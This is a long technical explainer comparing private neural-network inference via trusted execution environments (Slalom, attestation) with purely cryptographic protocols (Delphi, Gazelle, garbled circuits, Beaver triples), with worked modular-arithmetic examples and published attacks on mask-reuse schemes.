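# Private neural network inference with trusted hardware and with cryptography alone: a comparison

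## The problem of private inference and the tools for it

Private inference means running a neural network on an input that the machine's operator should not see, often with weights (the numbers the network learned in training) that the client should not see. Ordinary encryption protects data in transit and in storage, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and whoever controls the processor can then read it. One family of techniques addresses this problem with trusted hardware, meaning processors that prevent the operating system from accessing part of their memory. The other uses cryptography alone, so that machines can compute on data that stays encrypted or split into random-looking pieces throughout.

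### One prompt and the parties around it

Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a chat window and asks a hosted language model for a summary. The text travels over the internet encrypted, a server decrypts it, the model processes it, and the summary comes back encrypted. The doctor and the laptop's software are the client. The company that trained the model is the model owner, and the company whose machines run it is the operator. Real services can involve more parties. The *Security Model* documentation from Cohere, which sells hosted models, lists an infrastructure provider, a serving layer, a model provider and a service operator. The infrastructure provider has the most power of the four because it supplies the hypervisor, the software that runs and separates virtual machines, and without special protection it can read anything in the host's memory.

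The doctor wants to keep the notes secret, and also the summary, which repeats much of their content. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret because they are a commercial asset and can carry traces of the training data. *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018), which presents a cryptographic protocol for image networks, gives the example of a hospital that trains a network on its patients' retinal images to detect diabetic retinopathy. If the hospital publishes the network, it loses the chance to charge for it and may expose information about the patients. If it offers the network as a web service, users will worry about the privacy of their images, and the hospital may not want to receive them because of its liability in a data breach.

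Correctness is easier to overlook than privacy. A client who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the operator ran the promised model, substituted a cheaper one, or altered the result.

Tramèr and Boneh (2018) define all three goals in *Slalom*, which presents a system that splits a neural network between trusted hardware and an ordinary GPU. Here, F is the network, x is the input and y = F(x) is the answer.

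- **Integrity:** whatever the server does, the probability that the client accepts a wrong answer is less than some small t. The client may notice the cheating and abort, which counts as success.
- **Privacy:** the server learns nothing about x.
- **Model privacy:** if the server owns F, the client learns no more about F than y gives away. If the client owns F, the server learns nothing about it beyond such things as its approximate size.

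Under the condition "no more than y gives away", a client who sends a million prompts still learns whatever a million answers give away about the weights, and neither family of techniques prevents that. Sizes tend to leak as well. The protocol of Juvekar and colleagues hides every weight but reveals the number of layers, the size of each and the size of the client's image. For language models, the equivalent leak is the length of the prompt and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and found that papers treat such leakage inconsistently. Some model it formally, some exclude it from scope and some leave it out.

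### Who owns the model and who runs the machine

Without special tools, either the user must send sensitive inputs to the provider, or the provider must store its proprietary network on the user's device, as *Delphi*, a paper by Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues on a cryptographic system, explains. How harmful each option is depends on who owns the model and who runs the machine, and so does the meaning of "private inference".

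When the model owner runs its own machines, the input must be hidden from the server and the weights from the client. Much of the cryptographic literature is about this two-party case. If the client instead owns the model and rents the machine, the operator should see neither the input nor the weights. The problem is harder when the client, the owner and the operator are three separate organisations, for instance when a model developer rents servers from a cloud company. The input must then be hidden from the owner and the operator, and the weights from the client and the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers the use of trusted hardware to protect both the weights and users' data. If the weights are public, only the input needs protection.

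Das and colleagues sort privacy claims into input privacy, model privacy and mutual privacy, which covers both. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict end-to-end test, under which only the client can read the prompt and the completion. That test does not cover the weights, so a system could pass it with the model stored unprotected on the operator's disk. A claim of "private inference" therefore means little unless its makers specify what they hide and from whom.

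### Linear layers and activation functions

Almost every design in this field starts from the fact that each step of a neural network combines a linear layer with an activation function. The linear layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. Convolutions, the sliding filters of image networks, are a special case. The activation function σ then acts on each entry of the result, so the step computes σ(Wx). One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. GELU is a similar but smoother function used in many transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

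Nearly all the arithmetic is in the linear layers. Multiplying an input vector by a matrix with m columns and n rows takes m × n multiplications, while the activation function runs only n times. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that means 16,777,216 multiplications and 4,096 activations. More generally, Juvekar and colleagues state that the work in a linear layer grows with the square of the input size, while the work in the activations grows in proportion to it.

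Linear layers also have a convenient algebraic property. For any two vectors x and r,

W(x + r) = Wx + Wr.

Let r be a mask, a random vector used only once and added to the secret input x to hide it. A machine given only x + r can multiply it by the weight matrix W without learning x, and a party that already knows Wr can subtract it from the result to recover Wx. This does not work for activation functions such as ReLU. With a secret value of 3 and a mask of −5, ReLU(3 − 5) is 0, but it would also be 0 for any other secret value up to 5, so subtracting a number computed from the mask alone cannot recover ReLU(3), which is 3.

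This is why non-linear operations use most of the resources under encryption, as Das and colleagues describe, whereas matrix products do in plain inference. In a transformer, the non-linear operations include the activation function, softmax (which turns scores into proportions) and LayerNorm (which rescales a vector). Attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to others, is also harder under encryption because it multiplies two matrices that both derive from the input. Both factors are therefore secret, and multiplying two secrets requires a more complex procedure than multiplying a secret by a number that one party knows.

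Masks of this kind work on whole numbers modulo some p, but networks use fractions, so designers first scale the values and round them. For example, a weight of 0.3 multiplied by 256 is 76.8, which rounds to 77.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) lists three properties that a TEE must provide with some level of assurance: unauthorised parties cannot view data in use, change that data, or change the code. Those parties can include other programs, the operating system, the hypervisor, administrators, the infrastructure's owner and anyone else with physical access. Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an enclave. In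 a confidential virtual machine, the TEE protects the whole virtual machine. A confidential GPU has its own TEE, so it can process a model and its data without the host reading them.

In the doctor's case, the laptop would encrypt the notes under a key that only the enclave holds. The enclave would decrypt them, run the model in plaintext with ordinary arithmetic, and encrypt the summary before it leaves. But the doctor cannot tell from a distance whether the machine is an enclave or an ordinary server imitating one.

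Attestation lets the client check which code is running in the TEE. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The client checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the code it expects, and only then sends the notes. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues name the roles in this process in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document. An Attester produces evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises it, and a Relying Party decides what to do with the result.

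In one of their examples, a manufacturer ships devices that contain a machine learning model and wants nobody, possibly including the customer, to see the model's details. The manufacturer encrypts the model and releases the key only after the device's protected environment has passed attestation. For hosted language models, Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls for the model provider to verify the TEE before releasing the key to the weights, and for the user to verify it too. The same hardware can then satisfy two parties who do not trust each other or the operator.

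Attestation also gives a client reason to believe the answer is correct, because the client knows which code is running. But the signature only identifies the code, so somebody still has to inspect the code itself. A program that copies every prompt into a log file also has a valid fingerprint.

### Secret sharing

Cryptographic methods use no protected chip, so they have to hide the data from every machine that handles it. Their simplest tool is additive secret sharing. To share the number 7 between two servers, working modulo 101, the client picks a random number, such as 58, and gives it to one server. The other server receives 7 − 58, which is 50 modulo 101. The two shares add up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Each share alone is uniformly random and fits every possible secret equally well, so a server that holds only one share cannot learn the secret, even with unlimited computing power.

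Servers can do some arithmetic on shares without talking to each other. To multiply the secret by 3, each server triples its own share. The results, 73 and 49, add up to 21 modulo 101. In the same way, two servers that both know W can apply a linear layer to a shared vector by each multiplying its own share by W. If only one of them may know W, this local multiplication is not enough.

Masking is closely related to secret sharing, since a masked value x + r and the number −r are two additive shares of x. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018), the textbook for much of what follows, treats any encryption as a form of secret sharing, with the key as one share and the ciphertext as the other. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) refers to protocols that let several parties compute a function without showing each other their inputs.

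### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a party compute on ciphertexts without the key. Suppose the client encrypts 3 and 5 and sends both ciphertexts to a server whose weights are 2 and 4. The server multiplies each ciphertext by its weight and adds the results to get an encryption of 2·3 + 4·5 = 26, which it cannot read. The client decrypts this and gets 26, which is one entry of a matrix-vector product. Repeating the computation for every row of the weight matrix W gives a whole linear layer, with the input x hidden from the server and W never sent to the client. Because the client holds the decryption key, the scheme must also ensure that the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the weights beyond the result. Juvekar and colleagues list this as a separate requirement, function privacy.

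The example needs only addition and multiplication by known numbers, which comparatively simple schemes can do. Multiplying ciphertexts together takes more computation, and in many schemes the amount rises steeply with the number of successive multiplications. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any number of operations. Rivest and colleagues proposed the idea in 1978, and Gentry built the first scheme in 2009. Most encrypted language model systems use the FHE scheme CKKS, which does approximate arithmetic on real numbers. ReLU is awkward to compute even with FHE, because it requires a comparison, while these schemes provide addition and multiplication.

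Homomorphic encryption (HE) does not guarantee that the server computes the right result. A server can multiply by the wrong weights, and the client will decrypt the wrong answer without noticing. The Confidential Computing Consortium considers this the main difference between HE and a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### Oblivious transfer and garbled circuits

Protocols often use Boolean circuits for comparisons. This requires a building block called oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two secret messages and a receiver holds a choice bit, 0 or 1. The receiver gets the message it chose and learns nothing about the other, while the sender does not learn which one the receiver took. Evans and colleagues note that oblivious transfer is enough to build all of MPC.

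A garbled circuit is an encrypted Boolean circuit that a party can evaluate once without learning its intermediate values. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in the 1980s. In a simple example, two parties each supply one input bit to an AND gate. One of them, the garbler, picks two random keys for every wire, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. For each of the four rows in the gate's truth table, the garbler encrypts the key for the output bit under the two keys for the input bits. Three rows contain the key for 0 and one contains the key for 1. The garbler shuffles the encrypted rows and sends them to the other party.

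The evaluator needs one key per input wire. The garbler sends the key for its own bit, which looks random and so doesn't reveal the bit. For the evaluator's bit, the two parties use oblivious transfer, which gives the evaluator the right key without revealing the bit to the garbler. With these two keys, the evaluator can decrypt exactly one row of the gate's table. The row contains an output key, which the evaluator feeds into the next gate without knowing whether it means 0 or 1. A small decoding table translates the final keys into bits.

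Secrecy depends on the evaluator never holding both keys for the same wire. Running the same circuit again on a different input would reveal the missing keys, so every inference needs fresh circuits. Each ReLU activation in the network needs its own small circuit to test the sign of a number.

### Beaver triples and the two phases

Multiplying two shared secrets, as attention requires, calls for a different trick, which Donald Beaver published in 1992. The parties prepare shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. Neither party knows the numbers themselves. Later they want to multiply the shared secrets x and y. They compute shares of d = x − a and e = y − b and reveal d and e to each other. This is safe because a and b act as masks. Then

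xy = (d + a)(e + b) = de + db + ea + c.

Since d and e are now public, each term on the right is a public number, a share multiplied by a public number, or a share the parties already hold. Each party can therefore compute its share of xy on its own, though only one of them adds the public term de, so that it counts once. With x = 7, y = 5, a = 20 and b = 33 modulo 101, the triple's third number is c = 54, and the parties reveal d = 88 and e = 73. The four terms are 61, 76, 46 and 54, which add up to 237, or 35 modulo 101, the product of x and y.

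The triple does not depend on x or y, so the parties can make it in advance. Protocols with this structure have an offline phase, for work done before the input is known, and an online phase, for work done after it arrives. The online phase determines the delay that the user experiences. The parties can also prepare masks and garbled circuits offline. They can use this prepared material only once, however, so a busy service has to keep producing more as prompts arrive. The parties can generate triples between themselves by cryptographic means, or they can save a great deal of work by trusting an additional party, called a dealer, to produce correlated random values and distribute the shares.

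### How the parties may misbehave

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees, like an operator that runs the agreed software faithfully and logs every message. Evans and colleagues defend this model, though they admit the opponent can look very weak, because some parties are trustworthy today but cannot promise that nobody will break into their storage next year. A malicious party may do anything, such as garbling the wrong circuit or sending a malformed ciphertext to see how the other side reacts. Protocols that withstand malicious parties have more overhead, and even those usually let a cheater withhold the last message and leave the honest party without an answer.

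The benchmark in both cases is an imaginary ideal world where a perfectly trusted third party collects everyone's inputs, computes the function and returns only the outputs. A protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve only what the same attacker could achieve in that ideal world.

Some systems split the work between non-colluding servers, or add a non-colluding helper, because this reduces the overhead of the non-linear operations. Non-colluding means that the parties are assumed not to pool what they have seen. If two servers each hold one share of a prompt, the prompt is safe only as long as they never combine the shares, and semi-honest servers may combine them even after following every step of the protocol. Das and colleagues warn that two systems can therefore report the same overhead but offer quite different security guarantees.

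Most of the audited systems assume semi-honest parties. TEEs are designed to resist a stronger adversary, such as an operating system or administrator that actively tampers with the computation. So cryptographic methods do not offer stronger guarantees in every respect, even though they require no trust in a chip. A typical two-party protocol prevents a server that follows the protocol from reading the prompt, but gives the client no assurance if the server deviates from it.

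### The two families side by side

Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of five families of confidential inference, scored them on performance, utility and fit with the threat model. None of them met more than two of the three criteria, and which one a family missed followed from what its security rests on. For the two families here, that basis looks like this:

| | Trusted hardware | Cryptography alone |
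|---|---|---|
| Who holds the plaintext input | The client and the code inside the TEE | The client only |
| Who holds the plaintext weights | The model owner and the code inside the TEE; in designs like Slalom, also the untrusted GPU and its host | The model owner, who in two-party protocols also runs the server |
| What must hold for secrecy | The hardware resists physical and side-channel attacks, the manufacturer's signing keys are safe, and the attested code does not leak | The encryption is hard to break, the parties follow the protocol (unless it withstands malicious ones), and any helpers or dealer do not collude |

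## How Slalom and Delphi precompute masks for linear layers

Slalom and Delphi both move the slow part of a linear layer into the offline phase, before the input arrives. They use nearly the same method, although Slalom relies on an enclave and Delphi on cryptography alone. Gazelle, a protocol for image networks published by Juvekar and colleagues in 2018, instead computes each linear layer with homomorphic encryption after the input arrives, so the user waits for every encrypted product.

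One small layer can illustrate all three. Its weight matrix M has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), its secret input x is (5, 7), and all arithmetic is modulo 97. The correct output is Mx = (2·5 + 1·7, 3·5 + 4·7) = (17, 43).

### Gazelle multiplies while the user waits

The client encrypts x and sends the ciphertext to the server, which knows M in plaintext. The encryption scheme packs a vector into one ciphertext, with one number in each slot. The server can add two ciphertexts slot by slot, multiply each slot by a number it knows, and shift numbers between slots. These operations do not require FHE.

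The shifts take the most time. To compute one output, the server multiplies the slots of the input by one row of M. This leaves the products in separate slots, and the server can add them up only by repeatedly shifting a copy of the ciphertext and adding it to the original. With 1,024 inputs, that takes 10 shifts per row, or 1,280 for a matrix with 128 rows. Juvekar and colleagues instead pack the weights mostly along the matrix's diagonals. By their count, this takes 67 shifts when a ciphertext has 2,048 slots, and the whole product takes about 16 milliseconds on an ordinary machine.

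In the example, the server holds an encryption of (17, 43). It should not return this to the client, who would learn the layer's raw output, which can reveal more about the weights than the final answer does. Instead, the server picks a random vector, say (30, 60), and adds it under encryption. The client decrypts the sum and gets (47, 6), while the server keeps the negative of its random vector, which is (67, 37). These two vectors are additive shares of the output because they sum to (17, 43) modulo 97.

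A garbled circuit turns these shares into shares of the activation function's result. The client encrypts its new share, and the server adds its own to get the encrypted input for the next layer. Re-encrypting after each layer also resets the random noise in these ciphertexts, which grows with every operation and would eventually make decryption fail.

None of this can start before the input arrives, because the first product needs the encrypted input and the second needs the result of the first activation function. In *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference*, a review of this line of work, Mo, Garimella and colleagues (2023) put the slowdown from homomorphic encryption at four to six orders of magnitude compared with plaintext, which is a strong reason to move homomorphic encryption out of the online phase.

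### Slalom: the enclave prepares the correction

In Slalom, after attestation, the client opens an encrypted channel to an enclave on the server and sends it x. The enclave could run the whole network, but slowly. The server also has a fast GPU, which the client has no reason to trust. Tramèr and Boneh divide the work between the two. In VGG16, an image network, the non-linear steps make up only about 1.5% of the computation on a single processor thread, so the enclave runs those steps and has the GPU compute the matrix products.

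Before any input arrives, the enclave picks a random mask r, say (20, 30), and computes a correction term u = Mr. Here that is (2·20 + 30, 3·20 + 4·30) = (70, 180), or (70, 83) modulo 97. Once x arrives, three steps remain:

1. The enclave adds the mask and sends x + r = (25, 37) to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies this vector by M and returns (87, 223), which is (87, 29) modulo 97.
3. The enclave subtracts u and gets (17, −54), which is (17, 43) modulo 97.

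The enclave then applies the activation function in plaintext and moves to the next layer, for which it has prepared a different mask and correction. *SpliTEE* (2026), which adapts the scheme to language models, counts the enclave's run-time work per product as one vector addition and one vector subtraction.

The enclave doesn't have to store the masks, because it can regenerate them from a short secret seed. It encrypts the correction terms and leaves them in ordinary memory or on disk until it needs them.

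If every mask r is truly random, x + r is uniformly distributed whatever x is, so the vectors the GPU receives reveal nothing about x. In practice the masks come from a pseudorandom generator, so privacy also depends on nobody being able to distinguish its output from true randomness. It depends on the enclave too, because the enclave holds x in plaintext.

The enclave has to compute u itself, because whoever computes Mr sees r. *Slalom at the Carnival* (Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, 2024) points out that the published prototype computes the corrections outside the enclave, and that a comment in the code describes this as "obviously insecure" and a simplification. This flaw does not affect the protocol, but the code is unsafe to deploy as it stands.

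### Delphi: the client and the server prepare it together

Delphi (Mishra et al., 2020) has no enclave. The client chooses r, since only the client may know x. But the correction Mr also depends on the weights, which only the server may know, so neither party can compute it alone.

The server computes Mr under encryption and subtracts a random mask of its own, s, before the client decrypts the result. Without s, a client that picked r = (1, 0) would get Mr = (2, 3), the first column of M, and could recover the whole matrix with one such request per column.

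In the offline phase described by Mo and colleagues, the client encrypts r for each layer and sends it to the server. The server multiplies the ciphertext by M, subtracts s under encryption and returns the result, which the client decrypts to get Mr − s. With r = (20, 30) and s = (11, 50), this is (70 − 11, 83 − 50) = (59, 33). Gazelle computes the same kind of encrypted product, but here the encrypted vector is random and independent of the input, so the parties can do this hours before the user types anything.

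When x arrives, the client sends x − r = (−15, −23), which is (82, 74) modulo 97. The server multiplies this by M in plaintext to get (44, 57), then adds s to get (55, 107), which is (55, 10) modulo 97. This is the server's share of the output. The client's share is (59, 33), which it already had before x arrived. The two shares add up to (114, 43), which is (17, 43) modulo 97.

After a linear layer, Delphi's client and server each hold a share of the output, whereas Slalom's enclave holds the whole output. A garbled circuit combines the shares, applies ReLU and subtracts r₂, the mask the client prepared for the next layer. The server receives x₂ − r₂, where x₂ is the next layer's input, and can immediately multiply it by the next weight matrix.

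The client picks the masks for all layers in advance, so the encrypted products in the offline phase don't depend on one another and the server can compute them in parallel. Gazelle can't do this because each of its encrypted products depends on the previous layer's result.

### What the two schemes have in common

Slalom's correction term in the example is (70, 83). In Delphi the client holds (59, 33) and the server holds (11, 50), and these add up to (70, 83) as well. Delphi's two parties hold additive shares of the same vector that Slalom's enclave keeps in one piece. Slalom adds the mask to the input and Delphi subtracts it, but this makes no difference, because −r is just as random as r. Both schemes work because multiplication by M is linear:

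Slalom: M(x + r) − Mr = Mx

Delphi: [M(x − r) + s] + [Mr − s] = Mx

The weights also have to stay fixed between the two phases, since each correction term is valid for only one matrix. Tramèr and Boneh give this as a reason the masks do not work for training, where the weights change after every batch. Attention products with two secret factors have no fixed matrix either. An enclave can compute them itself, while a cryptographic protocol needs something like Beaver triples.

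Both schemes calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime, and the mask's ability to hide the secret depends on this. If the mask r were an ordinary number between −100 and 100, a masked value of 104 would reveal that the secret is at least 4. Modulo a prime, a uniformly random mask makes every sum equally likely, whatever the secret is.

To fit a network into this arithmetic, Slalom multiplies weights and inputs by 2⁸ and rounds them. A product of two scaled numbers contains the factor 2⁸ twice, so the enclave divides by it once after each layer and rounds again. The prime, p = 2²⁴ − 3, has to be larger than any value the network produces, or results would wrap around. Keeping it below 2²⁴ keeps whole numbers exact in the single-precision arithmetic that Slalom uses for speed. The rounding lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point in the networks Tramèr and Boneh tested. Mishra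 and colleagues cite Slalom for this number representation.

Work on trusted hardware has also borrowed from cryptography. Bruhns and colleagues trace Slalom's division into an offline and an online phase to earlier MPC protocols, such as SPDZ from 2012. So the resemblance between Slalom and Delphi is no coincidence, even though Slalom relies on trusted hardware for its security and Delphi relies on cryptography alone.

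### Why a mask works only once

Suppose Slalom's enclave uses r = (20, 30) again for a second input, x′ = (5, 9). The GPU has already received (25, 37) and now receives (25, 39). Subtracting the first from the second gives (0, 2), which is x′ − x. This difference doesn't reveal either input, but it does reveal that their first entries are equal and their second entries differ by 2.

The leak is worse if the attacker knows one of the inputs. An operator who is also a customer could arrange for a layer input of (0, 0), read r off the masked vector and recover any other input masked with the same r.

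In Delphi, reusing the server's mask s would expose the weight matrix M. A client that chose the masks r and r′ would hold Mr − s and Mr′ − s, and could subtract them to get M(r − r′). If r − r′ is (1, 0), the result is the first column of M.

Each fresh mask, however, takes a full matrix product to prepare. As a compromise, some designs have the enclave store a small set of K masks with their correction terms. For each input, the enclave combines the masks with new random coefficients, so two inputs almost never get the same mask. Because the layer is linear, the same combination of the stored corrections gives the right correction.

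Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that this is insecure. No matter how the enclave picks its coefficients, all the masks lie in a space of only K dimensions, and an attacker can filter that space out.

The smallest case is K = 1, where every mask is a multiple of (20, 30). Since 3·20 − 2·30 = 0, computing three times the first entry of any masked vector minus twice the second cancels the mask. If the random multiple is 7, the mask is (43, 16) modulo 97 and the GPU receives (48, 23). It can compute 3·48 − 2·23 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97, and the secret input (5, 7) gives the same value, since 3·5 − 2·7 = 1. An attacker who controls the GPU therefore learns an equation that the secret input satisfies, whatever the random multiple is. In the language model LLaMA-3 8B, one layer has 14,336 inputs, so with K = 10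 an attacker would get 14,326 independent equations about each of its input vectors, which leaves very little hidden.

To find the right filter, the attacker needs only slightly more than K samples of the masks alone, for instance from all-zero inputs. Saini and colleagues applied this attack to a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, which is meant to protect a company's model on a customer's own device. The system keeps the weights outside the enclave in a secretly shuffled order and uses the masks to hide the shuffling. The attack recovered the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer in about six minutes. It exploits a weakness in the protocol, so it works even if the enclave has no hardware flaws.

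Bruhns and colleagues proposed another shortcut. The GPU multiplies a list of public vectors by M in advance, and the enclave secretly chooses some of these vectors and adds them up to form a mask. The enclave can then get the correction by adding up the corresponding products, so it never multiplies by M itself. Their security proof assumes that the subset sum problem is hard, meaning that it is hard to work out from a total which numbers were added. But Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) found in *Maverick* that the vector version of the scheme can leak linear information about the input, which breaks its privacy claim.

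Maverick also builds each mask from a few vectors chosen secretly from a public list, each multiplied by a random number. Its list contains more vectors than the input has entries, and they span the whole space, so no single filter removes every possible mask. Its privacy depends on a version of the learning parity with noise assumption, under which such sparse combinations look random to anyone with realistic computing power. This guarantee is weaker than that of a truly random mask, but cryptographers have long studied the assumption, and the client no longer needs to compute a full matrix product for each mask.

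### Who computes the correction, and who sees the weights

The main difference between Slalom and Delphi is that Slalom's enclave may hold x, r and M together, so it can compute Mr as an ordinary plaintext product. In Delphi no party may know both r and M, so the same small calculation needs homomorphic encryption.

| | Gazelle | Slalom | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server multiplies by M online | The encrypted input | The masked input, on the GPU | The masked input |
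| Who holds the correction Mr | Nobody (not needed) | The enclave | The client and the server, as two shares |
| Who sees M | The server | The enclave, the GPU and the host | The server |
| Where the layer's output is | In shares, one with each party | In plaintext inside the enclave | In shares, one with each party |
| Where the parties are | On two machines | On one machine | On two machines |
| Check on the product | None | Freivalds' check | None |

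Both schemes hide M from the client but not from the machine's operator. Neither would therefore protect the weights of a secret model that a hospital runs on a rented cloud server. Merbaum and colleagues describe MOSAIC, a 2026 system that hides the weights from the untrusted GPUs but adds noise to the outputs and does not check the GPUs' work.

Slalom's enclave and GPU exchange vectors at every layer, for a total of more than 50 megabytes per image in VGG16. Tramèr and Boneh say this would be prohibitive if the two were not in the same machine. Delphi's client and server also have to communicate at every layer, but over a network.

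Maverick's private mode resembles Slalom without an enclave. The weights are public, and the client's own device masks the vectors, unmasks the results and computes the non-linear steps, as the enclave does in Slalom. Every matrix product takes a round trip, except for some that Maverick can combine. At 10 milliseconds per round trip, 100 products in a row would add a second to every token. Merbaum and colleagues therefore consider the mode practical only over fast links, such as those inside a data centre.

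### Checking the GPU's work

A mask hides the input but does not stop the GPU from returning a wrong product. Slalom detects wrong products with a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 to test whether AB = C for three large matrices. The verifier picks a random vector v and compares Cv with A(Bv). For n × n matrices, this takes 3n² multiplications, whereas computing AB in the usual way takes n³.

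That works well for a batch of inputs, or for a long prompt whose tokens pass through a layer together. But Merbaum and colleagues point out that it saves no computation for a single vector. To test whether y = Mx, the verifier would compare v·y with (vM)·x, and computing vM takes as many multiplications as computing Mx.

Slalom avoids this with precomputation. Because the weights are fixed and the enclave can keep v secret, the enclave chooses v and computes vM once, then uses both for every later input. With v = (4, 9), the product vM is (4·2 + 9·3, 4·1 + 9·4) = (35, 40). For the correct output, v·y = 4·17 + 9·43 = 455 and (vM)·x = 35·5 + 40·7 = 455. If the GPU changes y to (17, 44), v·y becomes 464, which does not equal 455 modulo 97.

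For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a check takes 8,192 multiplications instead of about 16.8 million. It also saves memory, because the enclave needs only v and vM for each layer, not M. Tramèr and Boneh report that this reduces the data the enclave must hold for VGG16 from 550 megabytes to 36.

A wrong answer rarely passes the check. Let d be the difference between the GPU's answer and the correct one. A wrong answer passes only if v·d = 0. At least one entry of d is nonzero, and once the other entries of v are fixed, exactly one value for the matching entry of v makes the sum zero. The chance is therefore 1 in 97 if v is random modulo 97, and in general at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of values from which the enclave draws each entry of v.

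Slalom draws the entries from the set S of whole numbers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, roughly 2²⁰ values, and runs two independent checks per layer. The chance of missing an error in a layer is then about 2⁻⁴⁰, or 1 in a trillion, which cryptographers call 40 bits of security. For n layers and k checks per layer, the chance of missing an error is at most n/|S|ᵏ, or about 1 in 22 billion for 50 layers with two checks each. One check would not have been enough with Slalom's prime p, because a single check modulo p has at least a 1 in p chance of missing an error, or about 1 in 17 million.

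The check depends on v staying secret. A GPU that knew v = (4, 9) could add (9, −4) to the correct output and return the equivalent of (26, 39), which would pass because 4·9 − 9·4 = 0. The GPU can also learn a little about v by returning a wrong result and seeing whether the enclave rejects it. Tramèr and Boneh show that the error bound grows at most in proportion to the number of checks that use the same v. After a million inferences with the 50-layer network, the bound would have risen to about 1 in 22,000, so the operator of a busy service would want to pick new vectors from time to time.

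Merbaum and colleagues found a way to check the output without a secret vector. Their method, Maverick, applies an error-correcting code to the output, and the client then recomputes a few randomly chosen entries of the encoded vector. The code turns even a single wrong entry into errors throughout this longer vector, so a small number of checks will almost certainly find one. Without the code, 40 checks would miss a single changed entry out of 4,096 about 99% of the time. The client needs an encoded version of M for these checks, which anyone can compute in advance and publish.

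Soter and TSQP, two other systems that use enclaves, add test inputs, whose correct outputs are known, to the data sent to the GPU. Soter makes its tests by combining ten stored inputs, and Saini and colleagues showed that the GPU can recognise these tests the same way it recognises reused masks. A dishonest GPU can then answer the tests correctly and falsify the rest. This attack does not work on Slalom's check, because v never leaves the enclave and the GPU receives no test inputs.

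Delphi has no such check because it assumes a semi-honest server. If the server added 1 to the first entry of its share in the example, the shares would add up to (18, 43), and the client would not notice. Freivalds' check would be hard to add because the client would need vM. Only the server knows M, so the client would have to get vM from the party it wants to check. A correct vM would also reveal a combination of the weights.

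MPC systems can use the check where these obstacles do not arise. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes an MPC system with trusted hardware and an optional version of the check, modelled on Slalom. The protected verifier freezes the GPU's claimed product before drawing the random vectors, so the GPU cannot adjust the product to fit them. The system permits the check only for matrices that the GPU may see anyway, not for the secret masks inside its multiplication triples, which the trusted hardware generates itself.

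## How activation functions are computed

Slalom and Delphi handle linear layers in nearly the same way but compute activation functions very differently. Slalom's enclave has the layer's output, (17, 43) in the example, in plaintext and only needs to check the sign of each number. It could compute GELU or softmax just as directly. Non-linear steps were a very small part of the computation in Tramèr and Boneh's measurements.

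Without an enclave, neither party may see the inputs to a ReLU, or even learn whether they are positive. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee et al., 2020) reports timings for Delphi's online phase on ResNet-32, a 32-layer image network. The linear layers took less than 0.1 seconds and the ReLUs took 6.99 seconds. The ReLUs therefore accounted for nearly all of the user's wait, although an enclave can compute them in almost no time.

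### Delphi's garbled circuit for ReLU

After the linear layer in the example, Delphi's client holds (59, 33) and the server holds (55, 10). Each ReLU needs its own garbled circuit. The one for the first entry has three inputs: the client's share 59, the server's share 55, and the client's mask for the next layer, say 12. Modulo 97, the numbers from 0 to 48 stand for themselves and those from 49 to 96 stand for negative numbers, so the circuit works as follows:

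1. It adds the shares to get 114 and subtracts 97, which leaves 17.
2. It compares 17 with 48. Because 17 is not larger, the value is positive and the circuit keeps it. Otherwise it would continue with 0.
3. It subtracts the mask 12 and outputs 5.

The server receives 5, which is the masked input for its next weight matrix, and the client already has the mask.

The server garbles the circuits in the offline phase. The client already knows its share and its mask, so it can also collect the keys for those inputs then. In the online phase, the server sends the keys for the bits of its own share, and the client evaluates the circuit and returns the output keys. Only the server can decode these keys, because a client that could decode them would add its mask to the output and learn the activation.

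A processor can add, subtract or compare two numbers with a single instruction, but a garbled circuit has to build these operations from gates that handle one bit at a time. Ghodsi, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Circa*, count four adders or subtractors, a comparator and several selectors in each ReLU circuit, totaling 17.2 kilobytes. *Tabula* (Lam, Mitzenmacher and colleagues, 2022) reports that the online phase adds more than 2 kilobytes of communication per ReLU.

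### Squares in place of ReLUs

Mishra and colleagues let Delphi avoid many of these circuits by replacing ReLU with a quadratic function such as x². A square needs only a multiplication, which two parties can do on shares with a Beaver triple. Since both factors are the same, one random number a and its square are enough. The parties reveal d = x − a and compute shares of

x² = d² + 2da + a².

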